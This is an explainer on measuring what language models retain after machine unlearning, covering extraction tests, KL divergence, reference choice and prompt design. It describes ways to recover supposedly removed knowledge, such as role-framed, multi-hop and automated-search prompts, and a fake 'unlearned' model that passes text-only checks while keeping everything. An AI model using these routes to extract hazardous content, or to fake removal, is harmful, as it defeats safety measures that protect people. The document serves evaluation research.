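# Measuring what a language model still knows after unlearning: extraction tests and token-level KL divergence

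## What unlearning is and what the two measurements ask

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds some chosen content, without retraining it from scratch. Language models learn from very large collections of text and can reproduce parts of them. The content to be removed is usually private information, copyrighted writing, or knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks. Training a new model on data that excludes this content would remove it cleanly, but is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods instead alter the existing model, mostly through a short round of further training.

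In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers. They write that unlearning should make a model stop memorising the content chosen for removal while preserving everything else. They also list the lack of a strict, consistent definition of unlearning as an open problem, and this lack causes much of the difficulty in measuring it.

The forget set contains the texts or facts that the model should lose, and the retain set contains those on which its behaviour should stay the same. The base model is the model just before unlearning, and the unlearned model is the model after it. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses "base model" in this sense, though other papers use the term for the general pretrained model before any adaptation. A retrained reference is a model that went through the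 same training without the forget set.

### Next-token distributions, decoding and teacher forcing

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Older models have a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Together these probabilities are called the next-token distribution, and papers write p(x_t | x_<t) for the probability of token x_t given all the tokens before it. To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

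As an invented example, the forget set might contain the sentence "Captain Ines Varga fed the gulls at Aldermoor pier before every crossing, in rain and in fog." The tester prompts the model with the name. If the rest of the sentence is twenty tokens long and the base model gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 at each step, greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, completes the sentence correctly every time. Sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, does so with probability 0.95^20, or about 36% of the time.

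The gap can also go in the opposite direction. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, point out that an unlearned model can start answering wrongly under greedy decoding while still giving the true answer the same probability as before, because a wrong token now ranks just above the right one. They call this an "illusion of forgetting".

Under teacher forcing, the model doesn't generate text. The tester gives it the true text up to each position and records its distribution for the next token. Suppose unlearning makes "watched" slightly more probable than "fed" after the captain's name. Under greedy decoding, the model writes "watched", continues with a different sentence, and may never return to the original. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the true word "fed" before it predicts the second position, and it may well get the remaining nineteen tokens right. Comparisons of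 two models' distributions usually rely on teacher forcing because both models need the same context.

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used a score of each kind in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. The first measures how much the model's continuations overlap with the true text when it is given prefixes of varying length. The second measures how often the model's top prediction for the next token is correct, given the true preceding text. They counted a sequence as forgotten only when both scores were at or below the average for text the model had never seen.

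A model can also lose memorised text but keep the facts in it. For example, it may lose the wording of the sentence about Captain Varga and still answer, when asked, that she fed the gulls. A copyright holder may object only to the wording, but a person who wants her address removed will not care how the model phrases it.

### Four methods

The measurements apply to any method, but the methods leave different traces.

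Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, so that each step makes that text less probable. Jang and colleagues applied it to chosen token sequences and reported little or no loss of general ability in larger models, but later tests on other data often failed to match that result.

Gradient ascent with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) retain term penalizes the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions on the retain set and those of the base model. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, so this method already trains on a quantity that a tester may later want to measure.

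Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO uses only rejected answers, in this case the forget-set answers, and lowers their probability relative to the base model. An answer's effect on training fades once its probability has dropped far below the base model's, which is why *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes NPO as a stabilised form of gradient ascent.

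Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal activations, the vectors it computes before producing its output. According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), RMU pushes the vectors for forget-set text towards random vectors and keeps the vectors for retain-set text close to those of the original model.

### Three benchmarks

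TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, tests how well a model can be made to forget invented people. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. Experimenters first train a model on all the profiles, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest. Since the authors do not exist, the experimenters know exactly where the model got its information, and they can make a retrained reference with little compute by training a fresh copy on only the authors to be kept. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language model unlearning.

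*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text for its two forget sets, one built from BBC news articles and the other from the Harry Potter novels. The retain set for the news task consists of other BBC articles. For the novels, it consists of pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki, so the model should lose the books but keep general knowledge about their world. *MUSE* scores wording and facts separately by having the model continue a passage from its opening and answer questions about the content.

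Unlearning can lower one score far more than the other. On the news articles, a variant of NPO that also trains on the retain set in the ordinary way cut the score for wording from 58.4 to 1.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, but cut the score for facts only from 63.9 to 54.6. Testing only whether the model could reproduce passages would have made the unlearning look successful.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, targets a field of knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that are close to hazardous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive parts. They unlearned only biosecurity and cybersecurity because they were unsure that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the damage to general ability. The model learned the content in pretraining, and the unlearning method uses research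 papers and code repositories that approximate the field, without access to the test questions.

This makes WMDP an awkward fit for extraction. The tester has no fixed passage to look for, and a multiple-choice score shows only which of four letters the model ranks highest, not what it would write. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve unlearning methods, mainly on WMDP, and argue that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning worked. They also found that gradient ascent and related methods, including NPO, often break the model's ability to generate text in response to forget-set questions, and that multiple-choice tests tend to hide this damage. Methods like RMU preserved generation better.

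### Two questions and two failures

Extraction tests measure whether the content can still be drawn out of the model. The tester prompts the model and counts how much of the forget set it reproduces. Token-level KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution has moved, and on which texts, by comparing the next-token distributions of the unlearned model and a reference model at each position.

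The questions correspond to two ways unlearning can fail. The method may leave the content in the model, or it may damage what the model should have kept. Lee and colleagues' results on the news articles include clear cases of both. In the table, the first two columns cover the forget set, and the last gives the score for questions about the retain set.

| Model | Wording, forget set | Facts, forget set | Facts, retain set |
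|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL retain term | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |

After gradient ascent, the model scores zero on the forget set and on everything else. The task vector method subtracts from the model's weights the change that extra training on the forget set would cause. This leaves the model about the same as before, and it still knows the content it was meant to forget. The KL retain term preserves much of the model's usefulness, but the model still scores well above the retrained reference on facts from the forget set.

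The collapse can be abrupt. Lee and colleagues stopped unlearning after the first pass through the data at which the retain-set score dropped below the retrained reference's, so for gradient ascent that score must have fallen from about 55 to zero within a single pass. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NPO, traces such collapses to a loss with no lower bound, because gradient ascent keeps pushing just as hard on an example that the model has already lost. The paper proves for a simplified classifier that gradient ascent moves away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves away only with the logarithm of that number. This slower drift does not always prevent collapse, since NPO alone still ended at zero on the news articles.

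Either measurement can mislead when used alone, as Captain Varga's sentence shows. Suppose that gradient ascent has ruined a model so that it prints "of of of" after any prompt. It reproduces none of the sentence's twenty tokens, so it gets the best possible result on an extraction test. A model that had lost only this sentence and could still write a good letter would get the same result. KL divergence distinguishes the two models, provided that the tester also measures it on text unrelated to the captain, where the ruined model's predictions have changed greatly and the other's have hardly changed.

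Suppose that a weak intervention lowers the probability of each correct token from 0.95 to 0.90 and distributes the difference over the alternatives in proportion to their old probabilities. The KL divergence from the base model is then about 0.017 nats per token (nats are the units used with natural logarithms), compared with at least 12.9 for the ruined model if it gives each correct token a one-in-a-million chance. Greedy decoding still prints the whole sentence after the weak intervention, even though the low KL divergence makes that intervention look gentle and precise.

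A high divergence on the forget set does not prove that unlearning succeeded either. Zhang and colleagues tracked it on TOFU while the model unlearned 10% of the authors. It rose very sharply under gradient ascent, with or without ordinary training on the retain set, but grew slowly and levelled off under NPO. They conclude that a moderate, stable value is preferable because the model then still writes fluent sentences with the wrong content, and they advise against maximising the divergence, which some earlier work had done. These interpretations all use the base model as the reference. If the reference were a retrained model, a small divergence on the forget set would be a good sign.

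Researchers already use both measurements, but seldom as a fixed pair. Jang and colleagues defined forgetting in terms of extraction. KL divergence is more familiar as a training term, as in the TOFU and MUSE baselines, than as a reported result. Zhang and colleagues come closer to pairing the two by plotting divergence from the base model alongside scores for forgetting and usefulness. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines the metrics of the three benchmarks and others in one software framework. Its metrics for memorised content include extraction strength, exact memorization, probability and overlap with the true text, but it does not list KL divergence. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues also find no consensus on which evaluations are best. A tester who combines extraction tests with token-level KL therefore has to draw on several lines of work, and there is no standard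 protocol for the details.

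## Choosing the reference model and the controls

KL divergence compares two models, so its value can't be interpreted until the tester chooses the reference model. The same unlearned model can be far from one reference and close to another, and a large divergence can be a good or bad result depending on the reference.

The sentence about Captain Varga shows why. Suppose only three words can follow her name: "fed", "watched" and "of". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025, while a reference model retrained without the sentence gives them 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. One unlearning method matches the retrained reference's probabilities, and another swaps the last two, giving 0.08 to "watched" and 0.90 to "of". Both methods have a KL divergence of 3.55 nats from the base model, but their divergences from the retrained reference are 0 and 1.98 nats, respectively.

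The table lists the result to hope for with each reference that a tester might use.

| Reference | Forget text | Retain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | High, but this shows only that something changed | Low |
| Retrained reference | Low | Low |
| Checkpoint from before training on the forget set | Low, apart from a shift that the retain set causes | High |

### What each reference can show

The base model is always available as a reference, because unlearning starts from it. On retain text, the unlearned model should predict almost the same tokens with almost the same probabilities, so the divergence should be low. The ideal is slightly above zero, since retraining without the forget set would also change those predictions a little. On forget text that the base model had memorised, a divergence close to zero shows that unlearning failed. A large divergence is not enough to show that it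 worked, because the ruined model that prints "of of of" also diverges widely from the base model.

A retrained reference sets the same target for both kinds of text. It also reveals over-forgetting, where the unlearned model gives the true answer a lower probability than a model that was never trained on it would.

TOFU-style setups offer a third choice, the pretrained checkpoint from before the fine-tuning on the invented authors. It knows none of them and costs nothing to keep. Since it never learned the retain set either, a low divergence from it on retain text would mean that unlearning had wiped out the fine-tuning. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured this in their own setup. Rolling a model back to the earlier checkpoint removed the forget set completely, but the loss on the retain set rose to 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for a retrained reference.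 (They call this checkpoint the base model, so their figures need care when set beside those of other papers.)

On forget text, the checkpoint is close to the right target but slightly off. Fine-tuning on the retain set changes how a model answers all questions of that kind, including those about authors who weren't in its training data. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* that even a model that had forgotten perfectly would therefore differ from the checkpoint. A tester who uses the checkpoint as a reference has to estimate that difference and subtract it.

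### How close unlearning methods come to retraining

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, propose a metric that measures the distance from a retrained reference directly. They call it Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE). The retrained and the unlearned model each write 100 answers to every question in the forget set, by plain sampling. For each answer x, the tester compares the probabilities that the two models assign to it:

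FADE = E_{x ~ retrained}[log p_retrained(x) / p_unlearned(x)] + E_{x ~ unlearned}[log p_unlearned(x) / p_retrained(x)]

The two terms in FADE are KL divergences over whole answers, one in each direction. Each equals the expected sum of the token-level divergences along the sampled text. FADE is therefore closely related to token-level KL, but it is computed on text that the models write themselves and summed over the length of an answer.

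TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one through a score called forget quality, which comes from a statistical test on how each model rates a paraphrase of the true answer against wrong answers. Zero is the best score, and more negative scores are worse. When Cho and colleagues applied gradient ascent to 1% of TOFU, forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still printed original answers word for word. When they computed the score with the original answers instead of the paraphrases, it fell to −31.05. A comparison with a retrained model can therefore miss answers the unlearned model still knows if it covers only one wording of each answer.

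None of the five methods tested on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B brought FADE down to the distance between retrained models with different random seeds. Under gradient ascent, with or without ordinary training on the retain set, the distance grew as unlearning went on. Under NPO, it often levelled off far from the target. A method that uses an inverted hinge loss came close to the ideal forget quality on 10% of the authors, but when asked for the profession of one forgotten author's father, the model repeated the word "the".

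Refusals also raise FADE. A model that was never trained on facts about the father guesses that he is, say, a dermatologist or a photographer, rather than declining to answer. One unlearned model replied that its understanding did not cover the subject, and the retrained model gave that reply a negative log-likelihood of 72, which means it would practically never produce it. Cho and colleagues count such a refusal as a failure, though someone who wants her address removed may be happy with one. But a refusal points to what the developer tried to hide. Before measuring, a tester should decide whether that matters.

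Unlearning can remove the right amount of probability from the deleted classes and still not match a retrained model, because it may move that probability to different classes than retraining would. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (Wu and Lim, 2026) measures the two results separately, using models that classify short customer messages by intent, such as a question about the timing of a transfer. On BANKING77, a dataset with 77 banking intents, Wu and Lim deleted all the training examples of four intents and retrained a reference model without them. Their first score, suppression, is the probability that unlearning removed from the deleted intents as a share of what retraining removed. Their second score, progress, is 0 if unlearning leaves the model's distance from the reference unchanged and 1 if the unlearned model and the reference agree exactly.

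| Method | Suppression | Progress towards the retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.04 |

RMU removed about as much probability from the deleted intents as the other two methods did, but ended almost as far from the retrained reference as it had started. Removing more probability did not help either. On CLINC150, a second dataset, a run that removed 1.93 times as much probability as retraining scored −0.39 for progress toward the reference, while one that removed 1.18 times as much scored 0.17.

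Wu and Lim measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL, over a fixed list of labelled options, and the suppression figures match only roughly. The size of the gap may well differ for free text, but the reason for it applies to any probability distribution, including one over 50,000 tokens.

### Restoration against suppression

Yang and Yeung tested which kind of unlearning method produces models closest to a retrained reference. They used nine small open models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on ordinary Wikipedia text mixed with eight invented facts, four to be forgotten later and four to be retained. They created the retrained reference by replaying the same training stream without the four facts to be forgotten. They used five random seeds per model, which gave 45 cases, and produced 820 unlearned models across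 them.

Restoration methods are meant to return the model to its earlier state on the forget set. This study uses two, the task vector method and KL reversion, which trains the model to match the earlier checkpoint on the forget facts and the base model on the retain facts. Suppression methods lower the probability of the forget-set answers without a target distribution. The ones in this study are gradient ascent and NPO, each with a retain term.

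The unlearned models being compared had a similar loss on the forget facts, so neither type of method could gain an advantage by forgetting less. Restoration methods ended at a KL divergence of about 2 to 4 nats from the retrained reference, while suppression methods ended at about 5 to 7, even after a search over 32 settings. The suppression methods had raised the loss on the forget facts far above the retrained reference's. They had also trained the models on the retain facts until the loss there was near zero, compared with 2.4 for the retrained reference.

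On TOFU with the small model Phi-1.5, KL reversion came within about 0.1 nats of the benchmark's official retrained model, while suppression methods ended 0.7 to 1.2 nats away.

Part of this lead follows from the design. KL reversion trains on a KL divergence from two models that together resemble the retrained reference, and the measurement used the same phrasings as the training. Yang and Yeung also tested other phrasings, and the result undercuts their first finding. Among unlearned models that looked adequate by KL, the loss on new paraphrases of the forget facts averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts the model had never learned, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability. The models still held the facts, which became detectable when the wording changed.

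The problem affected both groups of methods. A statistical screen for leftover knowledge excluded 77 to 87% of the models produced by KL reversion, gradient ascent and NPO. No KL reversion model met the study's final criterion, although KL reversion had produced the small distance on TOFU.

Choosing by KL alone could even reverse the ranking. In 15 cases, Yang and Yeung compared the model that had the lowest KL on the trained phrasings with one that was picked by a stricter rule using new paraphrases. The first had an average KL of 1.55 nats, but its loss on the new paraphrases differed from the retrained reference's by 5.17 nats. The second had a KL of 3.56 nats and a loss difference of only 0.80. That small difference is weak evidence, because the rule selects for it. The first model's large difference is stronger evidence that a low KL from a retrained reference indicates forgetting only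 on phrasings that the unlearning did not train on.

### Working without a retrained reference

All of this assumes that someone can retrain the model. Miao and colleagues object that nobody can in real use, and that a developer who had a retrained model would deploy it instead of unlearning. The objection is hard to answer for large models, but it doesn't apply to benchmarks, where retraining takes little compute and the aim is to study unlearning methods.

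An alternative, Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation (DCUE), compares the unlearned model with the checkpoint from before fine-tuning. A separate language model first picks out the words in each true answer that state the fact. The tester then records the probability that the unlearned model and the checkpoint give to those words, and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The tester repeats this on questions not used in fine-tuning. This second gap estimates the shift caused by the retain set, so subtracting it from the first leaves the part due to the forget set. A significance test turns the remainder into a p-value, which is close to 1 after successful unlearning.

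In simulations on two models, the p-values agreed almost perfectly with those from a real retrained reference. When Miao and colleagues applied DCUE to six unlearning methods, all six failed. After unlearning 20% of the authors from Phi-1.5, the p-values lay between about 10^−60 and 10^−53, compared with about 10^−60 for the base model and 1 for the retrained reference. The paper ranks the methods by how many times larger their p-values are than the base model's, but the ranking deserves little weight because the p-values are so small.

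DCUE works only if the model learned the forget set through fine-tuning and the earlier checkpoint still exists. This rules out most knowledge from pretraining, such as the material behind WMDP. DCUE can also understate what remains, because it subtracts the retain-set shift from the gap between the unlearned model and the checkpoint. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic obeys the triangle inequality, so the result is at most the true gap from a retrained model.

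Yang and Yeung instead screen an unlearned model by comparing its loss on each forget fact with the earlier checkpoint's. They make the same comparison for facts of the same type that no model ever learned. If the loss has fallen clearly more on the forget facts than on the never-learned ones, the model still holds knowledge. On prompts reserved for a single use, the screen rejected the base model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44.

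Passing the screen is necessary but not sufficient. Only 28% of the models that passed were statistically equivalent to models that had never learned the facts. Yang and Yeung also built a fake unlearned model by subtracting 10 from the base model's output scores for the forget-set answer tokens, which leaves all the knowledge in place. In 12 of the 45 cases, this model passed every test that only runs the model on text. Detecting it in those cases requires a relearning test or access to the weights.

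The screen also needs enough never-learned facts. With four never-learned facts and four forget facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 70, which cannot reach significance after correction for up to 20 candidate models, so every candidate passes no matter how much it remembers. With 16 never-learned facts, the smallest p-value is 1 in 4,845, which is small enough to reach significance after the same correction.

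The screen failed on TOFU for a different reason. The answers about forgotten authors follow patterns that a model can learn from the answers about retained authors, so even the retrained reference has a loss of only 0.5 to 2 nats on them, compared with about 8 on entirely new questions and answers. With the new questions as the baseline, every unlearned model seems to retain too much, and the screen rejected all 16 candidates with every seed.

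Yang and Yeung generalise this into a theorem. If two situations look identical to a tester without a retrained reference, but retraining would leave a different amount of knowledge in each, any fixed rule picks the same model in both and is wrong in one of them. Selection without a retrained reference can therefore be reliable only where the tester can infer, from what is visible, how well a retrained model would do on the forget set. The tester can do this for arbitrary facts, such as an invented code word, but not for facts that the retained data imply. The theorem covers rules that compare models against never-learned facts, and leaves open what a tester with access to the weights could do.

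Wu and Lim's results are evidence against relying on a small benchmark to predict how a method will behave on the real model. SimNPO, with settings chosen on BANKING77, moved 19 of 20 models measurably closer to their retrained references, but the same settings on CLINC150 moved the main test model further away.

For most deployed models, the base model remains the only practical reference for KL. Comparing the unlearned model with it can show whether the unlearned model has changed on retain text, but evidence of forgetting has to come from extraction tests.

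### Floors and ceilings

An extraction score also needs a floor and a ceiling for comparison. A model can produce part of an answer from the forgotten text without having been trained on it, because the question reveals it or the answer is easy to guess. The floor is the score of a model that was never trained on the text, and the ceiling is the score of the base model.

A retrained model and the model before unlearning can have similar scores. Miao and colleagues report figures for a modified TOFU which imply that Phi-1.5 scores about 0.47 before unlearning and about 0.42 when retrained on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. An unlearned model that scores 0.43 has therefore made most of the drop that retraining would produce, though it would look like a failure to anyone who expected zero.

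A simple way to use both controls is to compute (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). In the MUSE news results, gradient ascent with a KL retain term left 18% of the gain in wording score that came from training on the articles, and 56% of the gain in facts score. A negative value means the model scores lower than one that never saw the text, as plain gradient ascent does with its scores of zero.

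The floor depends on the prompts. Wu and Lim's retrained references still recognised 21 to 32% of the messages from deleted BANKING77 intents, because the intent names hinted at the answers. When they replaced the names with meaningless codes and retrained, recognition dropped to zero. When they kept the names but gave one retrained model 12 options instead of 77, its accuracy rose from 27% to as much as 80%. The tester therefore has to run the retrained model on exactly the same prompts as the unlearned one.

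If there is no retrained reference model, the checkpoint from before fine-tuning can provide the floor for extraction. This floor will usually be somewhat too low because the checkpoint has not learned the format of the answers.

Testing the base model guards against the opposite mistake. If the base model cannot reproduce the text under the chosen prompts, a low score after unlearning is not evidence that unlearning removed it. The base model also shows whether a pass mark is attainable. Yang and Yeung first required a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retain facts and a similar limit on a relearning check. The base model, which had learned those facts and lost none of them, met the first requirement in only 4 of 45 cases, and the retrained reference passed the full set of tests in one. Yang and Yeung then dropped the fixed limits and judged each unlearned model relative to the retrained reference.

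KL from a retrained reference has a floor above zero because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The tester can measure this floor by retraining twice with different random seeds and computing the KL between the two models. The KL between the base model and a retrained reference is the starting value before unlearning.

Cho and colleagues report FADE for image generators, where it relies on an approximation. For images in the style of Monet, two retrained models were 0.27 apart, and the base model was 84.4 from a retrained model. After one unlearning method, the model was 334.7 from the retrained model, farther than the base model, although a style classifier rated the unlearning 99% successful. *TILDE* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image generators, has since used FADE as one of its measures.

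The floor is less consistent for text. Cho and colleagues compared three retrained models on the question about the author's father, and the same group of guesses was likely in all three. The probabilities of single answers still varied a good deal. The negative log-likelihood of "a professional videographer" was 1.2, 2.8 and 6.4 in the three models. An estimate of the floor from a single pair of seeds may therefore be inaccurate, and averaging over many questions matters more than reporting extra decimal places.

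Yang and Yeung also rebuilt their reference model three times for one case in each model family. At the 90th percentile, the loss on a single fact differed between rebuilds by 0.93 nats in the median family and 2.92 in the noisiest. A tolerance based on that much noise is lenient. Of the 38 unlearned models that met their final criterion, 29 came from the noisiest family. When they applied the most stable family's tolerance to all of them, only 4 passed.

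With a small forget set, a model may not differ measurably from its retrained reference. When Wu and Lim deleted a random 5% of the training examples, their main test model differed from the reference by at most about twice the distance between models trained on identical data.

Studies that report KL from a single retrained model don't show how much retrained models differ from each other by chance. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) reports values between 0.38 and 0.48 for eleven variants of unlearning in an image classifier. The original model was trained for 50 passes through the data and the one retrained reference for 35. Some of the divergence may come from the shorter training and some from chance. Without a second retrained model, we can't tell whether the gap of 0.1 between the best and worst variants reflects a real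 difference.

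## Choosing the prompts

A model that doesn't produce the forgotten content in response to one prompt may still produce it in response to another. An extraction rate therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model, and two testers using different prompts can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The table lists the main kinds of prompt, with examples for the sentence about Captain Varga. The examples assume that the base model has also learned her nickname, Old Nessa, and the name of her boat, the Marigold. The last column is valid only if the base model answers correctly and a model that was not trained on the text does not.

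| Prompt | Example | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim prefix | "Captain Ines Varga fed the gulls at" | The model still holds the wording |
| Original question | "What did Captain Varga do before every crossing?" | Unlearning failed even on the question it trained on |
| Paraphrase | "How did Captain Varga spend the last minutes before sailing?" | The fact survives outside the trained phrasing |
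| Alias | "What did Old Nessa do before every crossing?" | The fact survives under another name |
| Multi-hop question | "What did the captain of the Marigold do before every crossing?" | The model can reach the fact through a related one |
| Reverse question | "Who fed the gulls at Aldermoor pier?" | The details still lead to the name |
| Role-framed question | The original question, put to the model as a character in a story | The model had stopped answering the plain question but kept the fact |

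### Prefixes of the forgotten text

A prefix test gives the model part of a forgotten passage and checks whether it continues with the true text. Early studies of memorisation in language models found that longer true prefixes raise extraction. A longer prefix makes it clearer which passage to continue, but it also leaves fewer tokens to get right. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.95, sampling has a 36% chance of completing Captain Varga's sentence from her name, a 60% chance of completing its last ten tokens and a 77% chance of completing its last five, though the model's memory is the same in each case. To compare prefix lengths fairly, the tester should score the same closing tokens each time and vary only how much true text comes before them. Jang and colleagues pooled prefixes of varying length into one score, which is compact but doesn't show how long a prefix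 the model needed.

The position of the prefix matters too, because unlearning can damage the start of a passage and leave the rest intact. For example, if unlearning has only made the model write "watched" instead of "fed" after a captain's name, a prompt that stops at the name recovers nothing, but one that includes "fed" may recover the rest. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, designed an unlearning method called JensUn++ to address this. It puts half of each answer's weight in the loss on the first token, because a model that starts differently never reaches the later ones. It also cuts true answers off at random points during training and teaches the model to switch to a refusal from there. A method without this refusal training may suppress only the opening, so a tester should include prefixes that begin in the middle of a passage and prefixes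 that end partway through an answer.

Longer prefixes also raise the floor. A model that was not trained on any text about Captain Varga may well complete "in rain and in" with "fog". An alias can reveal even more. If people had called her the Gull Captain, for example, the nickname would contain most of the answer. Each such prompt therefore needs its own floor, measured on a model that was not trained on the text.

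Automated prompt search makes this check more important. One metric in *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) searches for a string of tokens that makes the model print a chosen sentence, then counts how many output tokens match that sentence. Because the search uses the sentence as its target, the string it finds may contain part of the content.

### Other questions about the same fact

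Peleg and colleagues tested whether a model still gives an unlearned fact when the question changes. They took 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster, which Llama-3.2-3B had learned in pretraining, and unlearned them using only direct questions, which name the disaster and ask for a detail. For the test, they added indirect questions, which identify the disaster by its date or another clue, and reverse questions, which give the detail and ask what it belongs to. Each question had 15 wordings, and a fact counted as known if the model gave it in response to any of them. The table gives the percentage of facts still known.

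| Model | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

After unlearning with RMU, the model gives only 4% of the facts in response to direct questions. Adding indirect questions to the test raises this to 80%. Paraphrasing alone would not have revealed the difference, because the 4% already covers 15 wordings of every direct question.

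The reverse scores call for more caution because a model can sometimes guess the answer. A typical reverse question asks which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A model that retains only the fact that two shuttles were lost has a good chance of naming the right one, particularly with many attempts per fact. The low scores in the same column don't rule out guessing as the explanation for the high ones, because a model that refuses or prints nonsense isn't guessing.

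Peleg and colleagues also repeated the unlearning after adding reverse questions to the training data and making the retain set more varied. NPO's score on reverse questions fell from 92% to 0%, even though a different language model had worded the test questions. Indirect questions, which were not in the training data, still raised the share of known facts from 8% to 12% for NPO and from 8% to 68% for RMU. New wordings of a familiar kind of question can therefore be a much easier test than a new kind of question.

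### Aliases and multi-hop questions

Writing indirect questions by hand takes time, and the tester can't be sure that the model ever knew the connecting facts. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) generate the questions from what the model knows before unlearning. They ask the model about a person and have a language model break the answers into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They then ask about every new person or thing that the answers mention, expanding less at each step, and merge different names for the same entity. The facts form a graph, which for a celebrity has about 140 entities after three steps. A path of one link in the graph becomes a single-hop question, and a path of two or three links becomes a multi-hop question.

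They tested twelve unlearning methods with Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU and on RWKU, a benchmark built around 200 real celebrities. One method leaves the weights unchanged and only instructs the model to act as if it had forgotten. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on questions about the people the model was meant to forget.

| Benchmark and model | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
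| RWKU, base model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| RWKU, after unlearning | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| TOFU, base model | 92.8 | 86.3 | 78.6 |
| TOFU, after unlearning | 20.6 | 26.8 | 33.7 |

On RWKU, questions with more links recovered more knowledge after unlearning with any of the twelve methods. For the task vector method, the figure rose from 28.3% to 54.1%. The base model's figure fell, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the longer questions were easier. But longer questions also contain more clues, which could help a model guess, and Shah and colleagues compare the unlearned models only with the base model. On TOFU, a comparison with a model retrained without the forgotten data would have shown how much of the 33.7% comes from guessing.

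Aliases made a smaller difference. Referring to the connecting person or thing in a two-hop question by another name raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 29.4%. The rise was slight but appeared with every method.

Shah and colleagues suggest why multi-hop questions can still recover knowledge after unlearning. They decoded the model's internal activations into words and found that the answer to a single-hop question usually appears in the middle layers. For a two-hop question, the connecting entity appears in the first eleven layers and the final answer later. Unlearning may disrupt the single-hop pathway and leave the two-hop pathway intact. The researchers studied the model before unlearning and call this a candidate explanation, so it still needs to be tested on the unlearned models.

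A wrong answer to a multi-hop question is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the target fact, because it may have lost one of the other links. On RWKU, the unlearned models answered only 61.7% of questions about facts one step away from the target, compared with 98.9% for the base model. The tester should therefore ask about each link separately. Peleg and colleagues also object that, because the model itself is used to sort facts into those to forget and those to keep, some facts can be misclassified. A correct answer about a misclassified fact does not show that unlearning failed.

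The new questions changed the estimate of how much knowledge remains more than they changed the ranking of the methods. On RWKU, the ranking by average accuracy on one-, two- and three-hop questions correlated at 0.87 with the ranking by the benchmark's own questions. Simple questions may work nearly as well for finding the best method, but a tester can't rely on them to decide whether a fact is gone.

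### Text derived from the forget set

A publisher who asks a developer to unlearn a novel may expect the model to forget the plot and characters as well as the text. No list of questions covers everything that follows from a book, so Jia and colleagues generate test sentences automatically. They take the model from before unlearning, fine-tune a copy once more on the forget set, and use both models to write sentences and rephrase them repeatedly. Each round moves a sentence further from the forget set in embedding space, where a sentence's position is given by the model's internal vectors. They keep a sentence only if the extra training made it clearly more probable, it reads fluently, and its distance from its closest neighbours in the forget set is at least 1.5 times the usual distance between a forget-set sentence and its own closest neighbours there. One hundred such sentences make up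 a surrogate set.

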